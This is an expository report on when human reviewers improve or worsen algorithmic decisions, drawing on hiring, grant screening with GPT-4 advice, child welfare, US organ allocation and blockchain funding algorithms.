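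Hoffman and colleagues then tested whether, among 445 managers, those who departed from the ratings more often made better hires. They counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one, then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible. Suppose three green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one green and one yellow passes over two greens for the yellow, making two exceptions. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is one third. The average rate in the data was 22%.

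Managers who overruled the test more often hired people who stayed for less time. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed about 6% to 7% less time, even compared with those of other managers at the same location. This suggests that managers made some exceptions because of bias or mistaken beliefs, and not only because an interview revealed something the test had missed. The test also helped less at locations where managers overruled it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

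The main weakness is that the data show who was hired but not who received an offer, so if a green applicant turned a job down and the manager then hired a yellow, that counted as an exception. The researchers repeated the analysis for cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely, and got similar results. They also compared people hired as exceptions with applicants the same manager had passed over but who were hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer, than reds hired ahead of them. Managers did not seem to be trading length of stay for speed, since more exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour.

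This is evidence that many overrides were mistakes, but it does not show that firms should forbid them all, because some managers may have known something useful. The managers in this study also usually did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their errors. Hoffman and colleagues expect judgment to be more useful in skilled work. They cite Danielle Li and Leila Agha, who found that reviewers of scientific proposals notice signs of quality that CVs and other measurable facts do not reveal.

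### Advice that comes with written reasons

Language models can explain their advice in writing, which ought to help a reviewer check it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, tested this with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. In the programme's 2024 health equity challenge, 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some received a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some received the recommendation with written reasons.

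Screeners who had AI advice were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. They followed advice based on matters of opinion 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons, but reasons made no difference when the advice was based on factual criteria. Experts were no less affected than other screeners.

The reasons therefore had the most influence where they were hardest to check. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model's stated reasons are plausible text and may not describe how it reached its recommendation. A screener who finds them convincing may have learned nothing about whether the advice is right. When the model recommended failing a proposal on factual grounds, screeners who clicked through more of the material were more likely to override it, especially if it had given reasons. Reading closely may have led them to disagree, or they may have read closely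 because they already disagreed.

The experiment cannot show whether the extra rejections were mistakes, because nobody knows which of the 48 proposals should have passed. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models, so screeners would now have to be more selective for their overrides to help.

### How people and AI perform together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. These losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better.

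The field studies differ partly because they made different comparisons. The Colorado and Northampton trials compared people who had a score with people who did not, and people with a score usually do better. Hoffman and colleagues came closer to comparing people's decisions with the algorithm's, and the people tended to do worse. An agency that already uses a good algorithm and is considering adding a reviewer needs the second kind of comparison. The Colorado social workers also had an advantage that many reviewers lack, because they knew about the new allegation, which the algorithm did not take into account.

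Reviewers may be especially poor at catching discrimination. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Discrimination often shows only as a pattern across many candidates, so a reviewer who judges one file at a time may be unable to see it.

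Overrides can also introduce discrimination. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by Alex Albright on bail hearings in Kentucky, where judges overrode a risk tool's low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. They also describe a study of Maryland courts, where sentencing recommendations sometimes contain calculation errors. For violent offences, judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. Reviewers may therefore correct errors in one direction but not the other, as the Allegheny screeners did with scores that were too low and too high.

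### Green's critique of human oversight

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and government, argues that the usual rules on human oversight make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He first argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. They often cannot tell whether an algorithm's advice is good, and they both follow bad advice and override good advice.

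His second claim is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance. An agency can adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm and answer its critics by saying that a person always makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person takes the blame, while the officials who bought the system and the company that built it escape responsibility.

Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would need evidence that people could provide that oversight. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal and could reject it. Under this approach, the human oversight that European law requires would not be enough to make a system acceptable unless someone had shown that it worked.

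The child welfare studies count partly against Green's first claim. Screeners in Allegheny County did compensate for many wrong scores, and the Colorado trial is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. But the staff in these studies were trained and had their own sources of information, so the results do not apply to an official who sees only a score and a button to approve it. Green's rule would also need an exception for trials, because the Colorado agency could not have learned how its staff would use a score without letting them use one.

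Approval in advance also cannot catch a fault that appears later, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that technical faults are always possible. In Allegheny County, screeners who reviewed each case protected some children from wrong scores. They apparently did not discover the fault in the system, though De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest they might have if the tool had displayed the data behind each score. The county therefore still needed somebody to check the system as a whole. In such settings, Green's proposal is more persuasive as an addition to case-by-case review than as a replacement for it.

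One Douglas County team worried that a supervisor would overturn its decision "because of the score". If an agency questions staff only when they depart from a score, they can avoid blame by following it even when they believe it is wrong. Asking for reasons in a sample of all cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the score, would weaken that incentive.

### Arrangements that make review more useful

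The usual advice is to have reviewers judge a case before they see the score, which stops them from simply copying it. The two Colorado counties suggest that it matters whether teams see the score before or after they decide. In Douglas County, teams reached a decision first and then defended it against the score. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams heard the whole allegation, looked at the score and only then discussed what to do, and the score changed what they talked about. The counties differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. An agency could have each reviewer write down a provisional view after reading the facts, then reveal the score and require a fresh discussion of any disagreement. It could later use these notes to check whether the changes reviewers made after seeing the score were improvements.

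Reviewers need to be able to check the facts of a case independently of the algorithm, as the Allegheny screeners could. They also need enough time to do so. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research showing that people rely more on automated advice when they are under time pressure or the task is complex. Staff who replace experienced reviewers may never have judged a case without a score, so agencies may have to train them on cases with the score hidden.

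It also helps if reviewers know what the score leaves out. Grimon and Mills think the narrow scope of their algorithm was an advantage, because social workers knew that it covered family history and that they had to assess the current allegation themselves. Supervisors could still describe this division correctly at the end of the trial. But withholding information from an algorithm may make it less accurate, so it is worthwhile only if people use that information better than the algorithm would.

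Groups may review more fairly than individuals. In the Colorado trial, some racial and social gaps narrowed more when larger teams used the score, although the agency did not assign team sizes at random. Teams cost more than single reviewers, and their members can still all miss the same mistake.

Agencies can make overrides harder where reviewers have a poor record and easier where they have a good one. Allegheny County mildly restricts overrides by requiring a supervisor to agree before a mandatory investigation is skipped, but screeners still reversed a third of the mandatory-investigation marks. Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting the discretion of managers whose exceptions turn out badly, or giving them more feedback on the people they hire. Feedback is often missing. Before Allegheny County had its tool, screeners did not learn what happened to the families they had investigated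 or screened out, so they had little chance to improve.

An agency can also test its reviewers by giving them practice files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and measuring what share of the wrong scores they catch and what share of the correct ones they reverse. These shares are c and f in the formula at the start of this section. With them and an estimate of how often the algorithm is wrong, the agency can judge whether review is likely to reduce mistakes. People may be more careful in a test than in daily work, so the agency should compare the results with real cases where it can.

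Reviewers' habits change, so testing once how a score affects their decisions is not enough. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where a technical limit meant that teams could see risk scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, access to the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports and to choose a less intrusive kind of inquiry more often. The effects were small and did not extend to higher-risk reports. They were strongest in the first months and then faded, so an agency that measured them only at the start would have overestimated the score's later effect on decisions.

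## Categories, composite scores and overrides in US organ allocation

In the United States, the regional non-profit organisations that recover organs from deceased donors have been able to set aside a national ranking without anyone else's agreement, whereas staff who overrode a score in the child welfare studies often had to answer to a team or supervisor. The organisations set rankings aside much more often after 2020. The US system ranks kidney patients by category and lung patients by one weighted score, so it allows a comparison of categories, a composite score and human discretion.

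### How a kidney reaches a patient

About 90,000 Americans wait for a deceased donor's kidney each year. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the rules for offering these kidneys, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the OPTN. For each donor, a computer ranks the active, compatible patients whose hospitals have not ruled out that kind of kidney in advance. This ranking is called the match run.

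The order in which patients are offered a kidney depends first on the kidney. An index from 0% to 100% estimates how soon it will fail compared with others, with higher figures for worse kidneys. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile Index Rescoring* (He, Thomas and Reed, 2026) lists four ranges of the index with different priorities: 0–20%, 21–34%, 35–85% and 86–100%. Within each range, the rules sort patients into classifications by factors such as whether the patient is a child, how far away they live and how many donors' organs their immune system would reject. Everyone in a higher classification comes before everyone in a lower one. Points, mainly for waiting time, set the order within each classification.

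Suppose one classification covers patients at hospitals within 250 nautical miles of the donor, and the next covers those farther away. A patient at 249 miles who has waited one year then comes before a patient at 251 miles who has waited eight, no matter how many points the second patient has. Patients in the first classification get the first chance at every kidney in that range, and those in the next are offered whatever is left, whereas a quota would reserve a fixed share of the kidneys for a group.

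The boundaries between kidney categories matter too. In October 2024, OPTN removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the index. The share of kidneys in the best range that came from Black donors rose from 6.9% to 16.9%, so different patients now had priority for similar kidneys.

The procurement organisation offers the kidney in the order of the match run, and each patient's transplant hospital can refuse it. Hospitals therefore have some discretion even when everyone follows the list. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates With Lower Waiting List Priority* points out that one hospital's patients sometimes fill the whole local part of the list. That hospital can then refuse a kidney for its first patient and accept the same kidney for its fifth.

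### One score in place of the categories

OPTN's alternative is continuous distribution, which ranks all patients by a composite allocation score. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025) defines its parts. An attribute is a fact that counts, such as medical urgency. A rating scale turns each patient's position on that attribute into a number, and a weight sets how much the attribute matters. If each rating runs from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 100, then

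composite score = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + … + weightₙ × ratingₙ.

Under the US composite score, two extra miles lower a patient's score by a small fraction of a point instead of moving the patient to a lower classification. Data alone cannot determine the score's weights because it combines different aims, whereas the UK liver score estimates only the survival gained. A committee for each organ proposes the weights after modelling their effects, the public comments on the proposal, and OPTN's Board votes on it.

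Lungs moved to continuous distribution in 2023. Procurement organisations then bypassed the lung ranking more often than before, and in October 2025 the Board asked the lung committee for changes to reduce this. One option was to give more weight to placement efficiency, which made up 10% of the score at the time and favours patients whom the lungs can reach easily.

A small change in one attribute's weight can reorder patients. Suppose placement efficiency is worth 10 points out of 100. Hana scores 4 on it and 60 on the other attributes, for a total of 64. Ivan, who is nearer the donor, scores 7 and 56, for a total of 63. If placement efficiency rises to 15 points and the other attributes are scaled down proportionally to 85, Hana's total falls to 62.7 and Ivan's rises to 63.4. Ivan now gets the first offer, although neither patient's condition has changed.

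The committee's modelling linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. A weight of 15% combined with a new distance scale cut travel and avoided most of the harm to children and patients with blood type O, but short patients remained vulnerable. According to the minutes in OPTN (2025), every committee member was uncomfortable with changing the score, partly because bypassing had already fallen almost to its pre-2023 level. The committee nevertheless voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that combining the 15% weight with the new scale was the most responsible choice if the Board insisted on acting. The Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight to 15% as an emergency measure, but its resolution did not mention the new distance scale.

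In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups asked when the change would start, whether the public could comment, why the Board had overruled its experts and why it had acted on a problem that had largely resolved itself. The Board's resolution partly answered the question about public comment. It required a comment period within six months of the change taking effect, and the change would expire after twelve months unless the Board renewed it. But the groups said that nobody had explained this clearly to patients. Their letter described the committee as unanimously opposed, which leaves out its conditional vote. Their objection that the problem had largely resolved itself is stronger, because the committee had raised it too.

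A composite score makes the trade-offs visible, but it also lets a board change them for every patient in one vote. Removing a classification would have affected particular groups more visibly.

*Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation* (Liyanage et al., 2025) reports that the rise in overrides halted development of the kidney version. In September 2024 the Board told the kidney committee to deal first with unused kidneys and overrides, and in November 2025 it was still discussing how to restart work on the remaining organs. Kidney allocation therefore still uses the four ranges. In comments on the committee's 2025 update, one patient on the waiting list begged OPTN to finish the project, while a member in one region wanted a fast route for hard-to-place kidneys first. Another region asked whether small differences in composite scores are meaningful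 and whether some categories might still be needed.

### Why procurement organisations leave the list

A kidney deteriorates in cold storage, and each refusal prolongs that storage. Ashlagi and Roth (2026), in *Out of Sequence Offers*, note that hundreds or even thousands of patients may be offered a kidney before one accepts it. Since 2021, OPTN has prioritised patients within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, which brought more hospitals into each match run. Procurement organisations have also been recovering more kidneys of marginal quality, and federal regulators judge these organisations partly by how many of their organs are transplanted.

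Suppose an organisation has eight hours left and each offer takes an hour. If each of the next hospitals on the list has a 5% chance of accepting, following the list places the kidney 34% of the time. Skipping first to a hospital with a 60% chance of accepting, then returning to the list, raises this to 72%. But if the next hospitals each have a 30% chance of accepting, following the list succeeds 94% of the time and skipping adds only about 2.5 percentage points. The case for skipping therefore depends on knowing early that a kidney will be hard to place.

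In practice, the organisation usually makes an "open offer" to a hospital it expects to accept, and the hospital may give the kidney to any of its patients. Both the choice of hospital and the choice of patient then depart from the ranking.

The organisations' trade association told OPTN that sharing kidneys more widely had improved fairness but had also led to the loss of usable organs. It asked OPTN to allow for geography, since some organisations cover 3,000 square miles and others more than 800,000. It also supported a European procedure that offers an organ to several hospitals at once, gives them a time limit and then applies the normal order of priority among those that accept. The University of Arkansas, which runs a transplant programme, defended the right to "skip the list" and warned that tedious paperwork would waste organs.

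### How many kidneys went out of sequence

A kidney transplant counts as out of sequence if the organisation skipped somebody on the match run before reaching the recipient. *Health Equity*, a blog by the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman, cites a study that counted 342 such transplants in 2020 (2% of the total) and 2,927 in 2023 (16%). Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, counted 3,489 in 2023 and 4,595 in 2024 (22.6% of that year's transplants from deceased donors).

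The two counts for 2023 differ mainly because of how organisations record the patients they skip. Three standard codes identify an override, but staff sometimes enter "other" and explain in a free-text box. *Nonstandard coding of deceased-donor kidney out-of-sequence allocation* found 430 transplants recorded this way in 2023, up from 122 in 2021. Yu and colleagues included these cases by searching the text for words such as "expedited" and "aggressive". The 430 transplants would account for about three-quarters of the gap. Even the larger count misses some overrides, because an open offer may leave no distinctive code. None of these studies can count failed attempts, because the records do not show whether anyone tried to override the list for a kidney that went unused.

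Organisations also began skipping patients earlier in the list. In 2020 the median out-of-sequence kidney reached position 466 before the first skip, but in 2024 it reached only position 29. For donors with one kidney placed in sequence and the other out of sequence, the figure fell from 393 to 28. Each position is a patient, and one hospital may have many patients near the top. The median number of hospitals that received an offer before the first skip fell much less for these donors, from 14 to 10, so several hospitals had usually had a chance to accept the kidney before the organisation skipped anyone.

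Liyanage and colleagues found that the share of kidneys placed out of sequence in 2022 and 2023 ranged from zero at some organisations to 43% at another. Only a third of these kidneys had first been refused at least 100 times, a common threshold for calling a kidney hard to place.

### Who received the kidneys

Yu and colleagues compared the recipients of 4,313 pairs of kidneys. Each pair came from a single donor, but one kidney was allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence.

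| Recipients and transplants | In sequence | Out of sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Median position on the match run | 9 | 462 |
| Median years on dialysis, if any | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Transplant before starting dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Median hours in cold storage | 19.4 | 24.1 |

The kidneys placed out of sequence went to patients who had spent less time on dialysis and were more often privately insured. This does not prove that anybody favoured them for those reasons, because a hospital that has to use a kidney within hours may choose a patient healthy enough to come in at once, and such patients tend to be wealthier.

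Records from the University of Wisconsin suggest something similar. *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation* (Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues, 2026) compared 89 out-of-sequence recipients at the university with 409 others. The 89 were older, had waited about 400 days less and were less likely to have immune systems that make matching difficult, but did not differ by race or sex. The hospital says it was trying to give these kidneys to patients for whom the risks were acceptable. Survival was similar in the two groups, although 89 cases are too few to rule out a sizeable difference.

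A national ranking gives priority to patients who have waited a long time or are difficult to match because they have fewer chances of a transplant. Under an open offer, a hospital chooses among its own patients and cannot weigh them against those at the hospitals the organisation skipped, so even a sensible choice can conflict with this aim.

### Were fewer kidneys wasted?

*Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys* (Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found no appreciable change in kidney use between 2020 and 2023, although overrides increased. This suggests that overriding did not rescue many kidneys that would otherwise have gone unused. The paper also found that 41% of overrides involved kidneys in the better half of the quality index. The result for livers was similar. *Evolution of out-of-sequence liver allocation, 2019-2024* (Henson, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the out-of-sequence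 share rose from 5% to 18%, and that organisations that overrode the list more often did not obtain more transplanted organs per donor.

Those comparisons could hide a benefit of overrides, because kidney quality was declining and even more kidneys might have gone unused without them. The paired kidneys offer a better test of whether quality made the override necessary, since two kidneys from one donor share the donor's age and medical history. In all 4,313 pairs, a hospital had accepted one kidney through the standard list, usually near the top. If the organisation's main worry had been finding a hospital willing to use that donor's organs, it could have offered the second kidney to the hospital that took the first, but only 14% of the second kidneys went there. Those that went to other hospitals travelled a median of 171 nautical miles, compared with 99 for those that went to the same hospital.

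Some of this has innocent explanations. A hospital may not want to take two risky kidneys at once, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and the national records don't show damage to just one of a donor's kidneys. The two groups also differed slightly, because 58% of the out-of-sequence kidneys were right kidneys, which surgeons often find harder to transplant because the vein is shorter. The study includes only transplanted kidneys, so it can't show how many would have gone unused without an override. The study is good evidence that many overrides did not stem from poor donor quality, but it does not show that the second kidney would always have been accepted in sequence.

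Guan, Studnia and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Predictions for Assessing Hard-to-Place Deceased Donor Kidneys*, give the organisations some support. They trained a model to predict which donors' kidneys would go unused, based on what was known by the time surgeons cut off the organs' blood supply. The average predicted risk of non-use was 22% for donors whose kidneys were all placed in sequence, 40% for donors with at least one kidney placed out of sequence and 72% for donors whose kidneys went unused. On average, then, the organisations were overriding the sequence for donors whose kidneys were harder to place, but the data cannot show what would have happened to those kidneys without an override.

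A fall in overrides is another clue. He and colleagues compared the year to October 2024 with the following year, and the table combines their figures for all donors.

| Quality index | Out of sequence, before | Out of sequence, after | Kidneys used, before | Kidneys used, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% (best) | 8.0% | 5.6% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| 21–34% | 13.5% | 9.5% | 92.7% | 94.8% |
| 35–85% | 24.8% | 20.4% | 73.9% | 76.1% |
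| 86–100% (worst) | 29.6% | 30.7% | 29.6% | 33.4% |
| All | 20.2% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 72.0% |

Overrides became less common for all but the worst kidneys, where the argument for rescue is strongest, and overall use of kidneys rose. This would be expected if organisations had dropped the least necessary overrides, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of overriding less. The new quality index began at the same time and moved kidneys between quality ranges, and the organisations recovered about 1,200 fewer kidneys in the second year.

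### Oversight after the fact

Until 2025, an organ procurement organisation could stop following the ranked list from the match run without outside approval, and the hospital that accepted its open offer chose the patient. Both the organisation and the hospital gained from a quick transplant. Nobody represented the skipped patients at that moment, and their hospitals might never learn that a kidney had been available.

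An OPTN committee was supposed to review every override afterwards, but HRSA (2025) acknowledged in a letter of 30 May that the number of cases had made this difficult. It told the committee to look for patterns at each procurement organisation instead. The health secretary had issued a directive against overrides that February. HRSA also rejected the procurement organisations' legal defence, which relied on a federal rule against wasting organs. It said the rule lets a transplant hospital give an organ it has already received to another patient if the intended one cannot use it, but does not let procurement organisations skip the list. HRSA ordered a public dashboard and warning notices to organisations with many overrides.

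Overrides fell within months of the directive, according to early figures. The directive added no new approver, so close monitoring and the threat of consequences may have been enough to change behaviour, although other changes that year make this uncertain. Requiring an outside official to approve each override would have been a more direct check, but it would have taken up some of the time the override was meant to save.

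By April 2026, according to OPTN (2026), working groups had drafted a standard definition of an offer, criteria for an official fast route for kidneys and a system for auditing overrides. Parts of this work were paused or still in development, often because they needed new software. The fast route would make oversight easier because, once the rules define which kidneys qualify, any other departure from the list would be easier to recognise as a violation.

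### Deciding in advance when to rescue a kidney

There is wide agreement that some kidneys need a faster route. Joel Adler, a surgeon who worked on the paired-kidney study, said so in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, an interview with the study's first author, Yu (2026). Yu wants any such route to have a standard threshold, a required justification and oversight. Choosing the threshold is the difficult part. OPTN has considered the quality index, but an earlier experiment that sped up offers on that basis did not increase the use of kidneys.

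Refusals may be a better signal. A hospital that refuses a kidney for many patients at once probably doubts the kidney's quality, whereas a refusal for one patient may only reflect a poor match. Ashlagi and Roth cite data in which 28% of kidneys went unused overall, compared with 35% of those that one hospital had refused for several patients before the kidney was recovered, and 88% of those that five hospitals had refused in this way.

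Guan and colleagues tested such signals on 6,090 donors left out of their model's training data. They compared random pairs of donors, one whose kidneys went unused and one with a kidney that was transplanted, and measured how often the model gave the first donor a higher risk. A model that used refusals up to the moment the blood supply stopped did this 90% of the time. One that used biopsy results three hours later, but no refusals, did so 88% of the time. An organisation could therefore identify many doubtful kidneys before the biopsy, while there was still time to act.

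The model counts a kidney saved by an override as used, so it may underestimate the risk that the kidneys most in need of a faster route will go unused. Hospitals could also game a published trigger. If several bulk refusals opened the fast route, a hospital that wanted to choose the recipient freely would have a reason to refuse in bulk.

How much that hospital could gain would depend on how the fast route ranks patients. Ashlagi and Roth propose an adaptive list that a computer recalculates after each refusal, using everything known about the kidney by then. The next offer would go to the first patient on the new list, so any departure from the original order would follow a rule instead of one organisation's judgment. They also suggest offering a doubtful kidney to several hospitals at once and giving it to the one that accepts for the highest-priority patient. This saves time without letting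 a hospital pick a favourite, but surgeons would sometimes assess a kidney that then goes elsewhere. The UK makes a similar offer to all its kidney centres after a few refusals for reasons related to the organ. The UK has 12 centres and the US has more than 200, so American organisations would have to offer each kidney to centres in batches.

*Fixing a Mismatch* recommends a simpler change, a new category that gives older local patients priority for older kidneys. An organisation that now skips the list to place such a kidney nearby would then be following the list. The category needs no prediction model, but it brings back the hard boundaries that continuous distribution was designed to remove. It also would not help with a young donor's kidney that has a bad biopsy.

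Ashlagi and Roth want to test different triggers and batch sizes in different regions, because no one can tell from past records what would have happened to a kidney under another rule. Such trials would need a record of every open offer, including those that hospitals turn down. OPTN's draft definition of an offer would require organisations to document these offers electronically.

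## Funding schemes in which people choose among algorithms

In US organ allocation, a board makes the final decision on the weights in a composite score. Two schemes for funding open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt for free, instead let a wider group of people choose among competing algorithms. Both schemes serve Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record of transactions that many computers maintain together without a central operator. Optimism runs a network of blockchains that are built on Ethereum and cheaper to use, and it rewards useful software with its own digital token, OP.

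### From voting on projects to voting on algorithms

Optimism's Retro Funding pays projects for benefits they have already produced. At first, members called badgeholders voted directly on projects, and in one 2023 round they had to divide the money among more than 600 of them. *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, by Open Source Observer, the data project that measures results for Optimism, concludes that such large rounds turned into popularity contests. Open Source Observer also found that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable but bad at saying how much more.

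In a smaller round in 2024, the problem was instead that many voters gave something to every project and were wary of giving a lot to any. Carl Cervone, Open Source Observer's co-founder, estimated from memory that a small project typically received 1% to 2% of the money and a large one 3% to 5%. A large project could therefore have gained by applying as five small ones. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) shows that under every voting rule used in the first four rounds, a voter could sometimes gain by misstating their views.

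Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* (2024) proposed using data for measurement while people chose and adjusted the formula. Optimism called evaluation algorithms "inherently subjective" and hoped that several, each based on different values, would eventually compete. Season 7 (February to July 2025) put part of this plan into practice, with a budget of 8 million OP for applications and another 8 million for programming tools. Members voted once on an algorithm for each category, and the two winning algorithms determined the monthly payments.

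### Three algorithms, one set of data

The three algorithms for applications used the same four measures: the money users had deposited, the number of transactions, transaction fees and the number of active users. According to Open Source Observer's *S7*, each measure produces three figures. Adoption is this month's value. Growth is the increase since last month, or zero if the value fell. Retention is the lower of the two months' values. An application that goes from 10,000 transactions to 15,000 has an adoption figure of 15,000, growth of 5,000 and retention of 10,000.

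The Superscale algorithm gave most weight to adoption, Acceleratooor to growth and Goldilocks to retention. The table shows how each algorithm would divide the money among three applications if it counted only transactions and used only the measure it weighted most.

| Algorithm | Rising, 10,000 to 15,000 | Falling, 15,000 to 10,000 | Steady at 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superscale (current use) | 41% | 27% | 32% |
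| Acceleratooor (growth) | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Goldilocks (retention) | 31% | 31% | 38% |

The real algorithms were less extreme because they mixed the figures. A sample configuration in Optimism's public code repository, *Retro Funding*, matches the description of the Goldilocks algorithm. It weights the four measures equally, at 0.25 each, and it weights retention at 0.6 and adoption and growth at 0.2 each. The software rescales every figure to a range of 0 to 1 across the applicants, multiplies it by its weights, and combines the results by squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

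This last step favours projects that do well on only one measure over balanced ones, although Open Source Observer says the opposite. Suppose two figures have equal weight. A project with 0.5 on both gets √((0.25 + 0.25)/2) = 0.5, while one with 1 and 0 gets √((1 + 0)/2), or about 0.71. A plain average would give both 0.5. Members who voted for Goldilocks because they wanted balance were unlikely to notice this.

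*Retro Funding S7*, which Cervone posted as cerv1.eth, describes the ballot. Members could approve as many algorithms as they liked. Goldilocks received 53 approvals, Superscale 36 and Acceleratooor 16. Based on the turnout figure, about 91 members voted, so most approved only one algorithm. In the parallel ballot on programming tools, described in a post also titled *Retro Funding S7*, Arcturus received 51 approvals, Canopus 45 and Bellatrix 13. Seven more approvals for Canopus would have changed the algorithm for the whole 8 million OP. Arcturus rewards tools that many projects depend on, Canopus gives more weight to activity among developers, and Bellatrix favours newer, fast-growing tools.

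Members had less choice than three options suggest, because one team had built all the algorithms on shared data. In simulations with older data, every algorithm for applications ranked the lending service Aave and the exchange Aerodrome in the top three. An employee of Optimism's development company complained in *Retro Funding*, a discussion on the organisation's forum, that every option counted active users. Members who thought this a bad measure could not vote against it.

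### Changing the algorithm after the vote

Open Source Observer revised the winning algorithms every month. *Improving metrics and evaluation algos for Retro Funding* (2025) invited outsiders to report faults or submit code, and promised to review these submissions weekly.

The hardest dispute was over "GM" applications, which let people record a "good morning" greeting on the blockchain. They attracted many users and transactions, so they scored well. Critics in the forum said the activity was easy to generate and did little for Optimism, while others replied that it met real demand and brought in new users.

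In May 2025 the organisers cut the weight on active users from 0.25 to 0.175. One GM application's monthly reward fell from 25,000 OP to 15,000, although its transactions had risen by 45%. Changes among the other applicants also contributed. Open Source Observer explained these figures in the forum discussion and pointed out that all the monthly changes were public. It also doubted that members should choose an algorithm from simulations, and preferred to start with a reasonable attempt and let members respond to real payments. A developer of a GM application later objected that the organisers had altered an algorithm members had voted for, without a new vote or any notice to participants.

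Organisers need to change a measure once people start to exploit it, as Goodhart's law predicts they will. But this change cut one of four equal weights by 30%, so the vote had decided less than it seemed to. Optimism could have capped how much the weights could change in a month and required a new vote for larger changes. Organisers could then still have made corrections quickly, and members would have kept control over changes to the scheme's aims.

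### What the reviews found

After five of the six monthly payments, Optimism had awarded 6.6 million OP to 200 of 325 applicants in the applications programme and another 6.6 million to 97 of 242 applicants with programming tools. No application could receive more than 5% of a month's budget, a limit that Optimism's foundation set separately from the algorithm. The top recipient had earned about 330,000 OP in five months, almost exactly the maximum.

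Deposits in the applications grew by 21% between January and June, but excluding Uniswap and Morpho, they fell. There was no control group, and other incentive schemes ran at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the change Retro Funding caused. In *S7 ROI Summary & Learnings*, the Optimism Foundation called the return unclear and announced much smaller budgets for Season 8: 3.65 million OP for tools and 1.35 million OP for applications.

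Optimism's *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that software developers liked the regular payments and that some found measurement more credible than personal opinion. However, members voting on the algorithms struggled to understand how they differed, and many chose the one under which their favourite projects did best. From Season 8, Open Source Observer maintained the algorithms under the foundation's oversight, and members voted only on the budget and scope of each programme.

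Judging an algorithm by its results is reasonable, and Open Source Observer had found that people reveal their real opinions only after they see an outcome. The problem is that a voter may judge by the results for two or three familiar projects. A ballot could instead hide the projects' names and show how much each algorithm would give to new, small or fast-growing projects. Optimism didn't try this before it dropped the vote.

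Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the foundation would pause Retro Funding for at least a year to concentrate on its core software and business customers. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) added that community-led grants no longer fitted the foundation's strategy. In mid-2026, Optimism's *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause for the Citizens' House, which had voted on the algorithms, and cited low and falling participation. Neither decision was based on comparing voting on algorithms with voting on projects, so the pauses are weak evidence against voting on algorithms.

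### A jury that picks the model

Deep Funding comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Most software relies on other software, known as its dependencies, and the scheme is meant to work out how much credit each dependency deserves. According to Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026), the first map of these relationships had about 40,000 links. Anyone can submit a model that gives every link a weight. Human jurors compare a random sample of the dependencies, and the model that best fits their answers sets the payments for the whole map. The organisers may also use an ensemble of the best models. Buterin offered $250,000, of which $170,000 was for software projects and the rest for people who submitted models.

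Suppose the winning model assigns a project 10% of the credit for Ethereum. It splits this credit into 60% for the project's own work and 40% for its dependencies, and assigns half of the dependencies' part to one code library. The library then receives 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 2% of the $170,000, or $3,400, plus whatever it earns through other projects.

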